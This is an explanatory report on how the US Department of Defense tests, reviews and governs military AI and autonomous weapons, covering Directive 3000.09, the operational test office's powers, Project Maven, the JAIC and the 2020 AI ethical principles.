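# How the US Department of Defense has governed the testing and assurance of military AI

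## How the Pentagon tests and approves weapons, and why AI is hard to test

The US Department of Defense, also known as the Pentagon, builds and buys artificial intelligence (AI) to analyze intelligence, to run aircraft and ships without crews, and to recommend moves on the battlefield. Since 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, the department has written a series of rules for such systems: directives, ethical principles, toolkits and test manuals. One purpose of the rules is to keep the systems under human control. The other is assurance, meaning evidence, and an argument built on it, that a system will work as intended, within stated limits, in the conditions where troops will use it. (In September 2025 the department took "Department of War" as a secondary title, and some newer documents carry that name.)

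These rules add to the department's existing process for testing and approving weapons, and they depend on the same officials, laws and funding. Whether an AI rule has any force therefore depends on who in that process can see test results and who can delay a weapon because of them.

### From requirement to fielding

A large weapon program begins with a requirement, a statement of what the armed forces need to be able to do. Analysts compare ways to meet it, companies build prototypes, and a contractor designs the full system. A senior official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether the program may enter prototyping at Milestone A, full development at Milestone B and a first small production run at Milestone C. The Defense Acquisition University's guide *Operational Testing* places operational testing after Milestone C and before the decision to produce at full rate. Congress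 defined the small run, called "low-rate initial production", in federal law as the minimum quantity needed to supply units for operational tests, establish a production base and let output rise in an orderly way.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes developmental, operational and live-fire testing. Contractors and government staff do developmental testing during design to find faults and check the system against its specifications. In operational testing, which the government runs, ordinary military users use the system under realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it is effective and dependable enough for combat. In live-fire testing, government testers either attack a system loaded for combat to see whether it and its crew would survive, or fire a weapon at a realistic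 target to see what damage it does.

Congress wrote operational and live-fire testing into law after problems with earlier weapons and tests. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, Congress created an independent test office in 1983 because M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. It added live-fire testing in 1986, after unrealistic survivability tests of the Bradley fighting vehicle.

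### Who checks, and what they can do

The program manager sees most of the evidence first. Under *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the main rule on operational and live-fire testing, the manager budgets for the tests, keeps the data, tracks the faults and sets up the working group that plans the tests. The contractor supplies much of the early data. Neither is independent, and the manager has a reason to limit testing, because by law the program pays for its operational tests from its own funds and every added test uses up budget and time.

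In section 4171 of *Title 10*, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces, Congress bars the contractor's employees from the operational testing of a major program, except in jobs they would also do in combat. It also bars a company that helped develop a system from setting the criteria for evaluating it. Computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

Each service has an operational test agency, such as the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, which plans and runs the tests and writes its own evaluation. These agencies are independent of the program office but belong to the service that wants the weapon. Above them is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office), which Congress created in 1983. Under section 139 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the President appoints the director with the Senate's consent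 and must tell Congress the reasons for any removal. The director is independent of every official responsible for acquisition, may go directly to the Secretary of Defense without another official's approval, may send observers to any operational test, and has access to any department records the director considers necessary. Each January the director reports to the Secretary and to Congress, with an unclassified version if the main report is classified. Congress amended the section in December 2025. The current text, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office and the director to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. The director's duty is in slight tension with the requirement to be independent of the people who run that system.

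Section 4171 gives the director some control over timing. Nobody may begin operational testing of a major program until the director has approved the test plan, including its funding, in writing. The department may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the director has reported to the Secretary and to the defense committees in Congress. The report must give the director's opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The department may still expand production if the report is unfavorable. Officials may also put the system into operational use before the production decision, in which case the report follows "as soon as practicable".

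These powers apply only to "major defense acquisition programs", meaning those above a cost threshold and any others that the director designates. The director publishes an oversight list of the unclassified programs whose test plans and results the office reviews. Designation matters for AI because a cheap piece of software that picks out targets can fall far below the threshold, and then the statutory checks apply only if the director adds it. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the director can do so if a system provides a critical combat capability or if Congress has shown strong interest in it.

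The department's directive on the law of war requires a separate legal review before the department acquires a weapon. Lawyers in the service concerned examine whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it would by its nature cause superfluous injury, and whether troops can aim it at military targets. They do not measure error rates themselves, so for an AI system they depend on what testers can tell them about its behavior. The requirement comes from department policy, not statute, and the United States never ratified the 1977 treaty that obliges its members to hold such reviews. The services seldom publish the results.

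GAO and the department's Inspector General audit programs from outside the acquisition chain. The Inspector General is independent by statute, and the Department of War's *DoW Instruction 5025.01* (2026), the rule on how the department makes policy, expressly preserves that independence. GAO answers to Congress. Both can examine programs and publish findings, but neither can halt a program. GAO's December 2025 report on testing made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, and it was not legally required to carry out any of them.

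### Statute, policy and advice

Only Congress can change the duties in Title 10, but most of the rules on military AI come from documents that the department can rewrite on its own. Some of these documents are more binding than others.

| Document | What it does | Must officials follow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | Sets top-level policy and assigns authority | Yes |
| Instruction | Sets policy in one field, under the senior official in charge of it | Yes |
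| Manual | Gives procedures for carrying out the policy | Yes |
| Secretary's policy memorandum | Sets policy outside the usual drafting and review | Yes |
| Guidebook | Explains methods and good practice | No |
| Toolkit | Supplies checklists, worksheets or software | No, unless a binding document orders its use |

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's first test manual for AI systems, takes its authority from two directives, one of them Directive 3000.09, and sets procedures under the policy in Instruction 5000.98. All of these documents are binding. Guidebooks and toolkits are not on the department's list of formal policy documents, and a program manager can skip a step that appears only in a guidebook without asking anyone. GAO left guidance out of its audit of the testing rules because guidance is "generally not binding and therefore optional to follow".

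The memorandum is the quickest instrument. In May 2025 the Secretary used one to order the operational test office to cut staff and drop any function not required by statute. Another, in November 2025, called for less test oversight and simpler test requirements. Neither could remove the plan approval or the report that section 4171 requires. A memorandum can, however, override a duty that exists only in an instruction or a manual. Sections 139 and 4171 do not mention AI, and the duties specific to AI testing are mostly in instructions and manuals.

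### Faster routes and lighter tests

Since January 2020, program managers have been able to choose among six acquisition pathways, depending on what they are buying. Under Instruction 5000.98, testing requirements depend on the pathway. On the major capability pathway, the traditional one for ships and aircraft, a program must complete initial operational testing before full-rate production. This testing is a dedicated field test with trained operators and equipment built to the production standard.

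The urgent pathway is for needs that the department can meet in under two years. Its test strategy may be part of the acquisition strategy, and some testing can wait until troops have the system. The middle tier, for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, replaces the initial operational test with an "operational demonstration," but testers must plan the demonstration like a full test if the system will go straight into regular service. The department exempts programs on both pathways from follow-on operational testing, in which testers examine modifications, new threats and any loss of performance after fielding.

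Much AI would seem to belong on the software pathway, where the first usable version is due within a year of funding and new capabilities are due at least annually after that. A release may get a full operational test or a lighter operational assessment, depending on how critical it is to the mission. The service's test agency chooses which, and needs the operational test office's approval only for programs on the oversight list. Test agencies are also supposed to follow the developer's own testing, but only "as resources allow".

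### Why learned models strain the system

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI programs that follow human-written rules as "just software", to which standard test methods apply. A tester can read the rules, work out where they might fail and try those cases. In machine learning, developers instead show a model many examples and correct its wrong answers, so that it learns a procedure they did not write. That procedure is encoded in numbers called parameters, of which some computer-vision models have hundreds of millions and some language models have billions. Individually, these numbers have no plain meaning that a tester could check against a specification.

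A developer might train an image classifier, a model that labels pictures, to find military trucks in drone footage of a desert. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its labels match the ones people gave to the training pictures, so nobody writes down what a truck looks like. The model may come to rely on cues that happen to work in a desert, such as a dark shape on pale ground or a hard-edged shadow. It then does well on new desert pictures and passes its test. If a unit takes it to a forest, where branches hide half of each truck and the ground is as dark as the paint, the model may miss trucks or label a logging machine as one, and its confidence scores may look no different from before. The test was accurate for the desert, but the tester had no written rule to read that would have shown where the model would stop performing well.

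This is the general difficulty in the guidebook: small changes in input can alter a model's output, the output depends on the training data in complicated ways, and so testers cannot safely generalize from the cases they tried to the cases they did not. Its authors conclude that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. (The same office's web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, has the milder "challenging".)

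The developer can collect forest pictures and retrain the model, but retraining can change any of the parameters. The retrained model is therefore no longer the one that passed the test, and it may have become worse at finding trucks in the desert. With ordinary code, an engineer can often retest only the functions that a change affected. Engineers cannot limit the retest this way for a retrained model, so the cautious approach is to repeat the old tests along with the new ones, which is slow. For a program on the oversight list, the operational test office must receive the final test plan at least 30 days before the test starts, unless the parties agree otherwise, so a developer who retrains every month could have a new model by the day of the test.

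The statutory checkpoint also suits AI poorly. Congress attached it to the step from a small production run to a large one, which makes sense for tanks but not for a model, which costs almost nothing to copy. If the model is part of an aircraft, the checkpoint comes when the aircraft enters full production, perhaps years before anyone trains the version used in combat.

Instruction 5000.98 partly addresses this problem. Program managers must work out with testers how to detect drift (the gradual loss of performance after fielding) and which events should trigger a new evaluation. One suggested trigger is a substantial change in the operating environment, which would presumably include a move from desert to forest. The instruction also calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI systems, though the exemption for urgent and middle-tier programs still applies.

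### What counts as oversight

Four questions separate oversight from paperwork:

1. Is the reviewer independent of the program?
2. Can the reviewer see the evidence?
3. Can the reviewer stop or change the system?
4. Is there a case in which that happened?

Oversight here means review by someone for whom the first three answers are yes. The fourth question tests whether their power is real. If people carry out and document the steps but nobody has demonstrated any power to stop or change a system, that is process rather than oversight. Process can still be useful, since a checklist may lead an engineer to find a fault, but it leaves the decision with the people who want the system fielded.

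GAO is independent enough to meet this standard but lacks the power. The operational test office comes closest of any reviewer, because it can hold up a test by refusing to approve the plan, though it cannot veto production.

Requiring an actual case of a power being used is a strict test and will sometimes be unfair, because much of the record is secret and a tester who quietly persuades a program manager to fix a fault leaves no public trace. But the alternative is to credit a power merely because a document grants it. Checking from outside has also become harder. By the end of August 2026, the operational test office had removed every public report from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*), and members of Congress were demanding an explanation from the Secretary.

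## 2012 to 2022: the autonomous weapons directive and a review no weapon was known to have had

On November 21, 2012, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the first policy any country had announced on weapons that choose their own targets. It added a senior review to the usual approval process for some of these weapons, requiring three top officials to approve each one before formal development (Milestone B) and again before troops received it. As far as the public record shows, no weapon went through that review in the next ten years.

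### Why the department wrote it

The stated aim of the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The directive listed many possible causes, including coding errors, jamming, decoys, hacking and unforeseen battlefield situations. Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon policy analyst, led the drafting group. In *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, he describes the aim as keeping armed robots from "running amok". He also describes a more practical use for the policy, which was to tell developers what kinds of autonomy they could build without special permission.

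The department had already seen such failures. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down one American and one British aircraft, killing three airmen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. SpaceNews reported that the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief asked the Defense Science Board, an advisory committee, to investigate. *Patriot Wars* (2017), a study by the think tank CNAS with a preface by Scharre, examined what the military could learn about autonomy from Patriot.

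The deaths may well have influenced the drafters, but the directive does not mention them or Patriot. The new senior review would not have applied to Patriot anyway. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) explains that the 2012 rule exempted automatic defenses of that type.

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic had also called for a ban, but their report came out only two days before Carter signed, too late for the directive to have been a reply.

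### Three classes of weapon

The drafters classified weapons by what the operator decides. How advanced the software is makes no difference.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. With the AIM-120 air-to-air missile, for example, a pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and the missile steers itself to it.

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Gregory Allen describes one, the Israeli Harpy drone, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the think tank CSIS. With no one supervising, the Harpy circles an area for up to nine hours, listens for signals that match its library of enemy radars, and attacks the source.

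Autonomous weapons that a person can watch and stop in time are called "human-supervised" in the 2012 text and "operator-supervised" in the current one. One example is the Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person can track.

These definitions do not mention machine learning. The Harpy is autonomous although it runs on conventional software. A learned model that finds and ranks targets for a person to choose from counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, however hard it is to test.

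### What the 2012 rule required

The directive did not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Every other autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon had to go through realistic developmental and operational testing, including analysis of unexpected behavior in complex surroundings. If developers changed a weapon after its initial operational test, they had to run regression tests to look for faults the change had introduced. The operational test office could order a new operational test of the whole system if the change affected how it moved between operating states.

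Those testing duties applied whether or not a weapon needed senior review. The Department of Defense exempted three kinds of use from the review itself:

- Semi-autonomous weapons could apply lethal force. If one was aboard an uncrewed vehicle that lost contact with its operator, it could not go on to pick new targets by itself.
- Human-supervised weapons could defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks that were very fast or very numerous, but could not select people as targets.
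- Autonomous weapons could use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar.

Any other use needed approval from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three had to confirm five points before development and six before fielding.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
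| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment | The system, training and doctrine have demonstrated this |
| Timing | The weapon finishes an attack in the time its operators intend, or else stops or asks for instructions | No separate item |
| Safety | The design minimizes the likelihood or consequences of failure | Sufficient safeguards are in place |
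| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and reliability under those conditions |
| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have, and use, adequate training and doctrine |
| Controls | No separate item | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
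| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

None of these items specifies an error rate. Testing had to meet a standard proportionate to the harm a failure could cause, and the three officials decided what that standard was. They could stop a weapon, and their first review came before the department had spent most of the money on it. Their independence was less clear because, although none of them worked for the program, the under secretary for acquisition was the department's chief weapons buyer. The operational test office was better placed to be neutral but had no vote. It helped set testing standards and evaluated the weapons already under its oversight.

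The three officials could also ask the Deputy Secretary to waive all the requirements except the legal review in a case of "urgent military operational need", a phrase the directive did not define. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the waiver a loophole within a loophole, because the senior review was already a way around the default limits.

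A service that wanted such a weapon was supposed to submit it for review. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the rewritten directive, points out two gaps in the original. The acquisition process did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the review ("no box to check"), and the directive did not name an office where a service could start one. In practice, the service that wanted the weapon was therefore the first to decide whether the rule applied to it. In 2018, the department abolished one of the three signers' posts when it split the acquisition under secretary's job in two, and by 2022 it had not updated the directive to match.

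### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central requirement, which also covers exempt weapons, is that a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2019) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". The right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within one weapon. This judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

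The directive's requirement for human judgment is weaker than requiring a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person selects the target or approves each attack. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, illustrates the difference in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) with Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun. A commander authorizes its use to protect the ship, and a sailor turns on the automatic mode. Both exercise judgment, although nobody approves the individual shots. Horowitz extends the argument to an imagined missile that uses computer vision to search for an aircraft after launch, when no one can call it back. He considers the decisions to authorize force and launch the missile sufficient human judgment, as they are with the AIM-120, an existing air-to-air missile.

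The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson, Elissa Smith, advised a reporter not to write that the department had such a requirement. Many people believed the department did. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of requirements for defenses against drones, said that policy obliged the military to keep a person in the decision cycle. Human Rights Watch had made a similar mistake in a 2013 review, listing a human in the loop as a basic requirement of the directive. In the same review, Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator managing a dozen supervised weapons could exercise an "appropriate" level of judgment, a question the directive gives a tester no way to answer.

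### Ten years without a known review

The earliest evidence comes from Frank Kendall, who was one of the three signers as under secretary for acquisition in the Obama administration. He told Scharre that no weapon had been autonomous enough to trigger the review: "We haven't had anything that was even remotely close to autonomously lethal."

In March 2019 the Army faced headlines about "killing machines" over ATLAS, a project to help vehicle crews find and aim at targets faster. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) discussed whether secret programs might already be using the waiver to build lethal AI. Smith replied that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review".

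Later that month the Congressional Research Service also reported that no weapon had gone through the process. The Service presented this as a deduction, writing that the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons and "therefore" none had gone through review, so it is weaker confirmation than it looks. The Congressional Research Service (2020) repeated the finding in December of the following year and added that the department was reportedly preparing a handbook for the reviewers.

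Horowitz, by then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, spoke about the directive at a symposium on May 17, 2022 (Air Force Times, *Time is now to reconsider autonomous weapons rules, Horowitz says*, 2022). He confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022).

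By November the wording had softened. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) said the United States was "not currently known to be developing" such weapons and that none was "known" to have gone through review. The handbook was still in preparation. The new wording could be ordinary caution, since no report of a review had appeared. But Human Rights Watch recorded that on January 30, 2023, days after the department reissued the directive, an official told campaigners he could not comment on individual weapons. The public record shows no review up to the end of 2022.

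Breaking Defense noted that the 2019 statement, with its wording "required to undergo", would be true if no weapon had qualified for the review, but also if the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for one that did. A waiver seems less likely, because Smith was answering a question about waivers, and Kendall and Horowitz described a process that nobody had triggered. The department has not published a record of waiver requests that would settle the question.

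### Did the rule work, or did weapons avoid it?

In the CSIS commentary, Allen argued that a weapon had to satisfy 11 requirements and get signatures from three very senior officials, and that the "strongest proof" of the rule's rigor was that no organization in the department had even tried to get approval. This is a weak inference, because nobody would have tried either if nobody had wanted such a weapon or if services could easily classify their weapons as exempt.

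There is better evidence that the directive deterred people from developing autonomous weapons, but some of them had misread it. Horowitz writes that many people inside the department thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, and that this belief became a real barrier to building them. Pelini, who worked on defense against drones, thought the directive forbade a kind of autonomy that, as Allen points out, it expressly exempted. The directive's deterrent effect was not a safety screen, because it applied to permitted weapons as well as doubtful ones.

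The directive could also have changed weapons without any review, by steering developers toward the exempt classes. This steering was partly its purpose. Scharre calls the exempt classes a "green light" for uses of autonomy in line with existing practice, and everything else a "yellow light". By 2019 the Army was starting to field active protection systems, which automatically shoot down rockets fired at a tank and fit the defensive exemption. Designers could also have kept a person in charge of target selection to stay exempt, but no published design history shows a team doing so.

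A less flattering possibility is that the definitions let weapons avoid review. A weapon's class depends on how its developers intend troops to use it. Some homing missiles find a target only after launch, and the Department of Defense counted these as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics made it likely that only the chosen targets would be in the seeker's view. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on the tactics.

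Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary from 2014 to 2017, described to Scharre a missile that troops would fire 150 nautical miles toward a Russian battalion without knowing which of its vehicles the missile would hit. The missile would choose among tanks, artillery and infantry vehicles by preset priorities. Work had no objection, since a person would still launch the weapon and specify the types of target. The missile could be classed as semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt, if the battalion counted as a "specific target group" that a human had selected, but someone could also argue that the missile selects its own targets. Under the 2012 rule, the service proposing the missile would classify it first, and if the service chose the exempt class, the three signers might never hear of it. Critics have questioned whether LRASM, a US anti-ship missile, has too much autonomy, but that doesn't prove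 it was misclassified.

The simplest explanation is that few such weapons were ready. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2013 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and Kendall's account is consistent with this. Software was poor at picking out a parked tank against cluttered ground, especially in grainy radar images. A Pentagon research program called TRACE was meant to fix this, and its project description called the false-alarm rate of radar image recognition "unacceptably high" for both people and machines. The review also did not apply to laboratory work or experiments. In 2023 the most advanced autonomous projects, such as the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental, according to Breaking Defense.

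Immature technology can explain why the United States had no autonomous tank hunter, but it is a much weaker explanation for the lack of an autonomous radar hunter. The Harpy is decades old and finds radars without machine learning, because an active radar broadcasts its own position. Kendall thought that autonomous attacks on radars could be possible "relatively soon". Lack of demand is a more plausible reason. Larry Schuette, research director at the Office of Naval Research, told Scharre that he saw little military need to go beyond weapons that a person launches at a chosen target. He did not expect this reluctance to last through a major war. He said the Navy had rejected unrestricted submarine warfare in the 1920s and 1930s, then ordered it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

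Immature technology and low demand are the most directly supported explanations for the lack of known reviews in the directive's early years. Kendall, whose signature the review required, said that nothing had come close. His statement does not cover the years after he left, when computer vision was improving quickly.

Internal records and interviews could distinguish between the explanations. If the definitions were letting weapons avoid review, records would show that the services had classified weapons that search wide areas as semi-autonomous based on tactics alone. If the directive was influencing designers, early designs would include autonomous modes that engineers later removed, citing the directive as the reason. Deterrence is harder to trace because there would be no written proposals to examine, so researchers would have to interview the people who might have written them. To judge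 whether the technology was ready, researchers would need test results from prototypes that were about to enter formal development.

Congress has since asked for part of this evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Secretary must report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and must notify Congress of any waiver. Neither requirement clearly covers weapons that a service has classified as semi-autonomous.

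## 2017 to 2021: Project Maven, the first AI office and the ethical principles

While no weapon was going through the senior review, the Department of Defense began using machine learning in work the review did not cover. Its first large effort, Project Maven, used software to find objects in drone video for intelligence analysts, and the team that ran the project also checked the software. The department set up an AI office in 2018, and in February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for all of the department's AI. The first published outside examinations covered management, security and progress, but did not measure the accuracy of any model.

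### A team that checked its own software

By 2017 the department had millions of hours of video, more than its analysts could handle. On April 26 of that year, Deputy Secretary Robert Work created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work told the team to organize the labeling of training data, obtain algorithms and computing power, and connect the results to existing military systems in "90-day sprints". To support the campaign against the Islamic State, the first software had to detect and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts to them.

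Marine Corps Colonel Drew Cukor, the team's chief, gave more detail at a conference that year. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, the team was starting with 38 classes of objects. Companies would supply the algorithms, while government analysts and engineers cleaned up the data. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". He gave no goal for limiting missed objects or false alarms, and an analyst who gets through three times as much video could also make more mistakes.

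Work's memo does not mention testing. He made the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence responsible for overseeing Maven, and one of that under secretary's directors ran it. A steering group brought in senior people from the Joint Staff, the services and the department's lawyers. The operational test office received a copy of the memo but had no role.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) describes how Maven and the Army checked contractors' work. Between September 2018 and February 2020, Maven and the Army Contracting Command awarded three contracts to ECS Federal, one to MORSE Corporation, and a cooperative agreement to Carnegie Mellon University and other academic institutions. The Army's contracting officer appointed an official at the Army Research Laboratory to manage the contracts day to day, and made Maven's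 chief the "technical monitor", who judged the contractors' technical work. The developers delivered an improved algorithm every six months. Maven's staff inspected each version's performance by reviewing test reports and modeling results, then sent their findings to the laboratory official, who kept the quality file.

Maven's staff were therefore independent of the contractors but not of the program, whose success depended on getting algorithms into use. The two Army officials were outside the program, but they relied on Maven's chief for technical judgment.

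The Inspector General concluded that the monitoring complied with federal contracting rules, but found that Maven had never written down its metrics and procedures, so the knowledge could be lost when staff left. The team produced written procedures and an acquisition guide before the final report came out, and the Inspector General closed the related recommendation. A second recommendation, that the department's acquisition officials consider adopting Maven's methods elsewhere, was still open when the report was published.

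This review covered contract management. The evaluators interviewed officials remotely and read documents, but did not test any algorithms. The Inspector General had also evaluated Maven itself in November 2019, but that report is classified, so the public cannot tell whether the Inspector General found faults in the software or whether Maven changed anything as a result.

### An AI office with two jobs

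The idea of a central AI office came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of members from companies, universities and nonprofits that advises the department's leaders. GovAI's *JAIC* traces the idea to the board's first recommendations, in October 2016. On June 27, 2018, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan established the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) under the department's Chief Information Officer, Dana Deasy.

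The center was supposed to provide common standards, tools and data for the whole department. But Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported that the services kept authority over projects under $15 million. This limit has the same weakness as the cost threshold in the testing statutes.

The JAIC's first director was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (no relation to the Deputy Secretary is implied by the shared surname). In Senate testimony, Shanahan (2019) described its task as speeding up the delivery of AI and scaling its impact across the department. The JAIC ran its own projects, including one for disaster relief and one to predict when equipment parts would wear out. The Deputy Secretary also wanted it to write a governance framework and standards for AI, which made the same office responsible for delivering AI quickly and writing the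 rules for judging it.

Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act, which became law on August 13, 2018, required the Secretary of Defense to put one senior official in charge of coordinating AI work. That official had to write a strategic plan, speed up development and fielding, and produce guidance on which AI information to classify. Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018) also lists a duty to work with other officials on ethical and legal policies for using AI in operations, and a study of the field due within a year. The Secretary also had a year to define AI.

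The closest section 238 came to requiring testing was a call for continuous evaluation of AI capabilities, which the DoD Inspector General's 2024 evaluation of the effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's governance mentions in its background. Congress gave this duty to the same organization it had told to speed up fielding. In 2020, the Inspector General's office compiled a list of the JAIC's duties from the act, the department's AI strategy and the Deputy Secretary's orders. The list did not include independent testing.

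The department was also slow to name the senior official. The Deputy Secretary formally designated the JAIC's director to the role in October 2019, almost 14 months after the act became law. He gave the director and a senior research official until March 2020 to present a formal AI policy, a division of responsibilities and a governance structure.

### Drafting the principles

In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for AI. Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, chaired the board, according to Klare's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019). The board's *AI Principles* describes a 15-month study with two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables, whose participants included AI researchers, retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. The board consulted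 more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It then tested the draft in a tabletop exercise and in a classified session where participants looked for weaknesses.

The board pointed out that Directive 3000.09 did not address AI as such and did not cover AI outside weapons. General laws and test rules applied to a system like Maven, but the department had no policy written specifically for such systems.

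The board published its proposal on October 31, 2019. Secretary Mark Esper adopted the five principles in a memorandum dated February 21, 2020, and the department announced them three days later. The principles apply in and out of combat. The table paraphrases the adopted text from the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* and shows what a tester could do with each principle.

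| Principle | In plain words | A tester could measure | A tester could not measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and answer for how they develop and use AI | Whether a named person is in charge at each stage, and whether operators understand the system's limits | Whether the amount of judgment was "appropriate" |
| Equitable | The department takes steps to reduce unintended bias | Differences in error rates between groups of people or types of object | How big a difference is too big |
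| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the system, and auditors can check its data, design and methods | Whether the records exist and another team can reproduce the results | How much understanding is enough |
| Reliable | Each system has defined uses, and testers check it in those uses throughout its life | Error rates, breakdowns and security flaws in the defined uses | Which error rate is acceptable |
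| Governable | The system does its job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off | Whether the off switch works, how fast it works, and whether the system catches faults that testers introduce | Whether the system would catch a problem that nobody had imagined |

The five ethical principles contain no numerical thresholds for test results. A tester could not use them alone to decide whether a model that misses one truck in ten passes or fails. Programs had to set their own thresholds, as they already did for other equipment.

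"Reliable" was the most useful principle for testers, although Esper's version was looser than the board's. The board wanted each system to have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", and wanted testers to check its "robustness", which usually means how well it performs when conditions change. In the adopted text, "domain of use" became "uses" and "robustness" became "effectiveness". For a model that finds trucks in desert footage, a domain of use would naturally include the desert. Under the adopted wording, a program manager could describe the model's use simply as finding trucks, and a tester would have a weaker argument for including forest pictures in the test.

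The board's text also made people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, a word that Esper's version omits. It called for steps to "avoid" bias that would harm people, while the adopted text calls for steps to "minimize" bias and does not mention harm. Other changes strengthened the principles. The adopted text replaces "should" with "will" and extends the requirement to understand a system from technical experts to all "relevant personnel", which could include commanders and testers.

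The Defense Innovation Board explained some of its choices in a longer supporting document. It took the phrase "appropriate levels" of judgment from Directive 3000.09. It avoided the word "fair" because the military wants an unfair advantage over its enemies. It expected the principle on bias to matter more away from combat, and gave the example of a model that helps choose whom to promote, which could repeat any bias in the records it learned from.

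The board was most specific about escalation, the danger that fast AI systems on opposing sides will react to each other before anyone can intervene. It suggested considering safeguards like the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on stock exchanges. These could be limits on the force a system may use or extra authorizations for certain operations. Testers can easily check such a limit, but only if a program has set one, which the principles don't require.

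JAIC's *A Closer Look* names the center as the "focal point" for coordinating how the department would apply the principles, a role that does not by itself include the power to stop a program. The board had made 12 further recommendations, including a steering committee to keep AI projects consistent with the principles, a classification of AI uses by ethical, safety and legal risk, and a way to assess whether the department was applying the principles properly. By mid-2020 the department had a steering group, though its published description does not include a power to block a system.

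### The 2020 audit

In June 2020 the DoD Inspector General published the first broad outside audit of the department's AI management, *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data and Technology* (2020). The auditors had planned to look for gaps in how the department governed its AI, protected it and handled ownership rights. They found no department-wide governance framework to audit, so they examined progress toward one, along with data security at four military services and two contractors.

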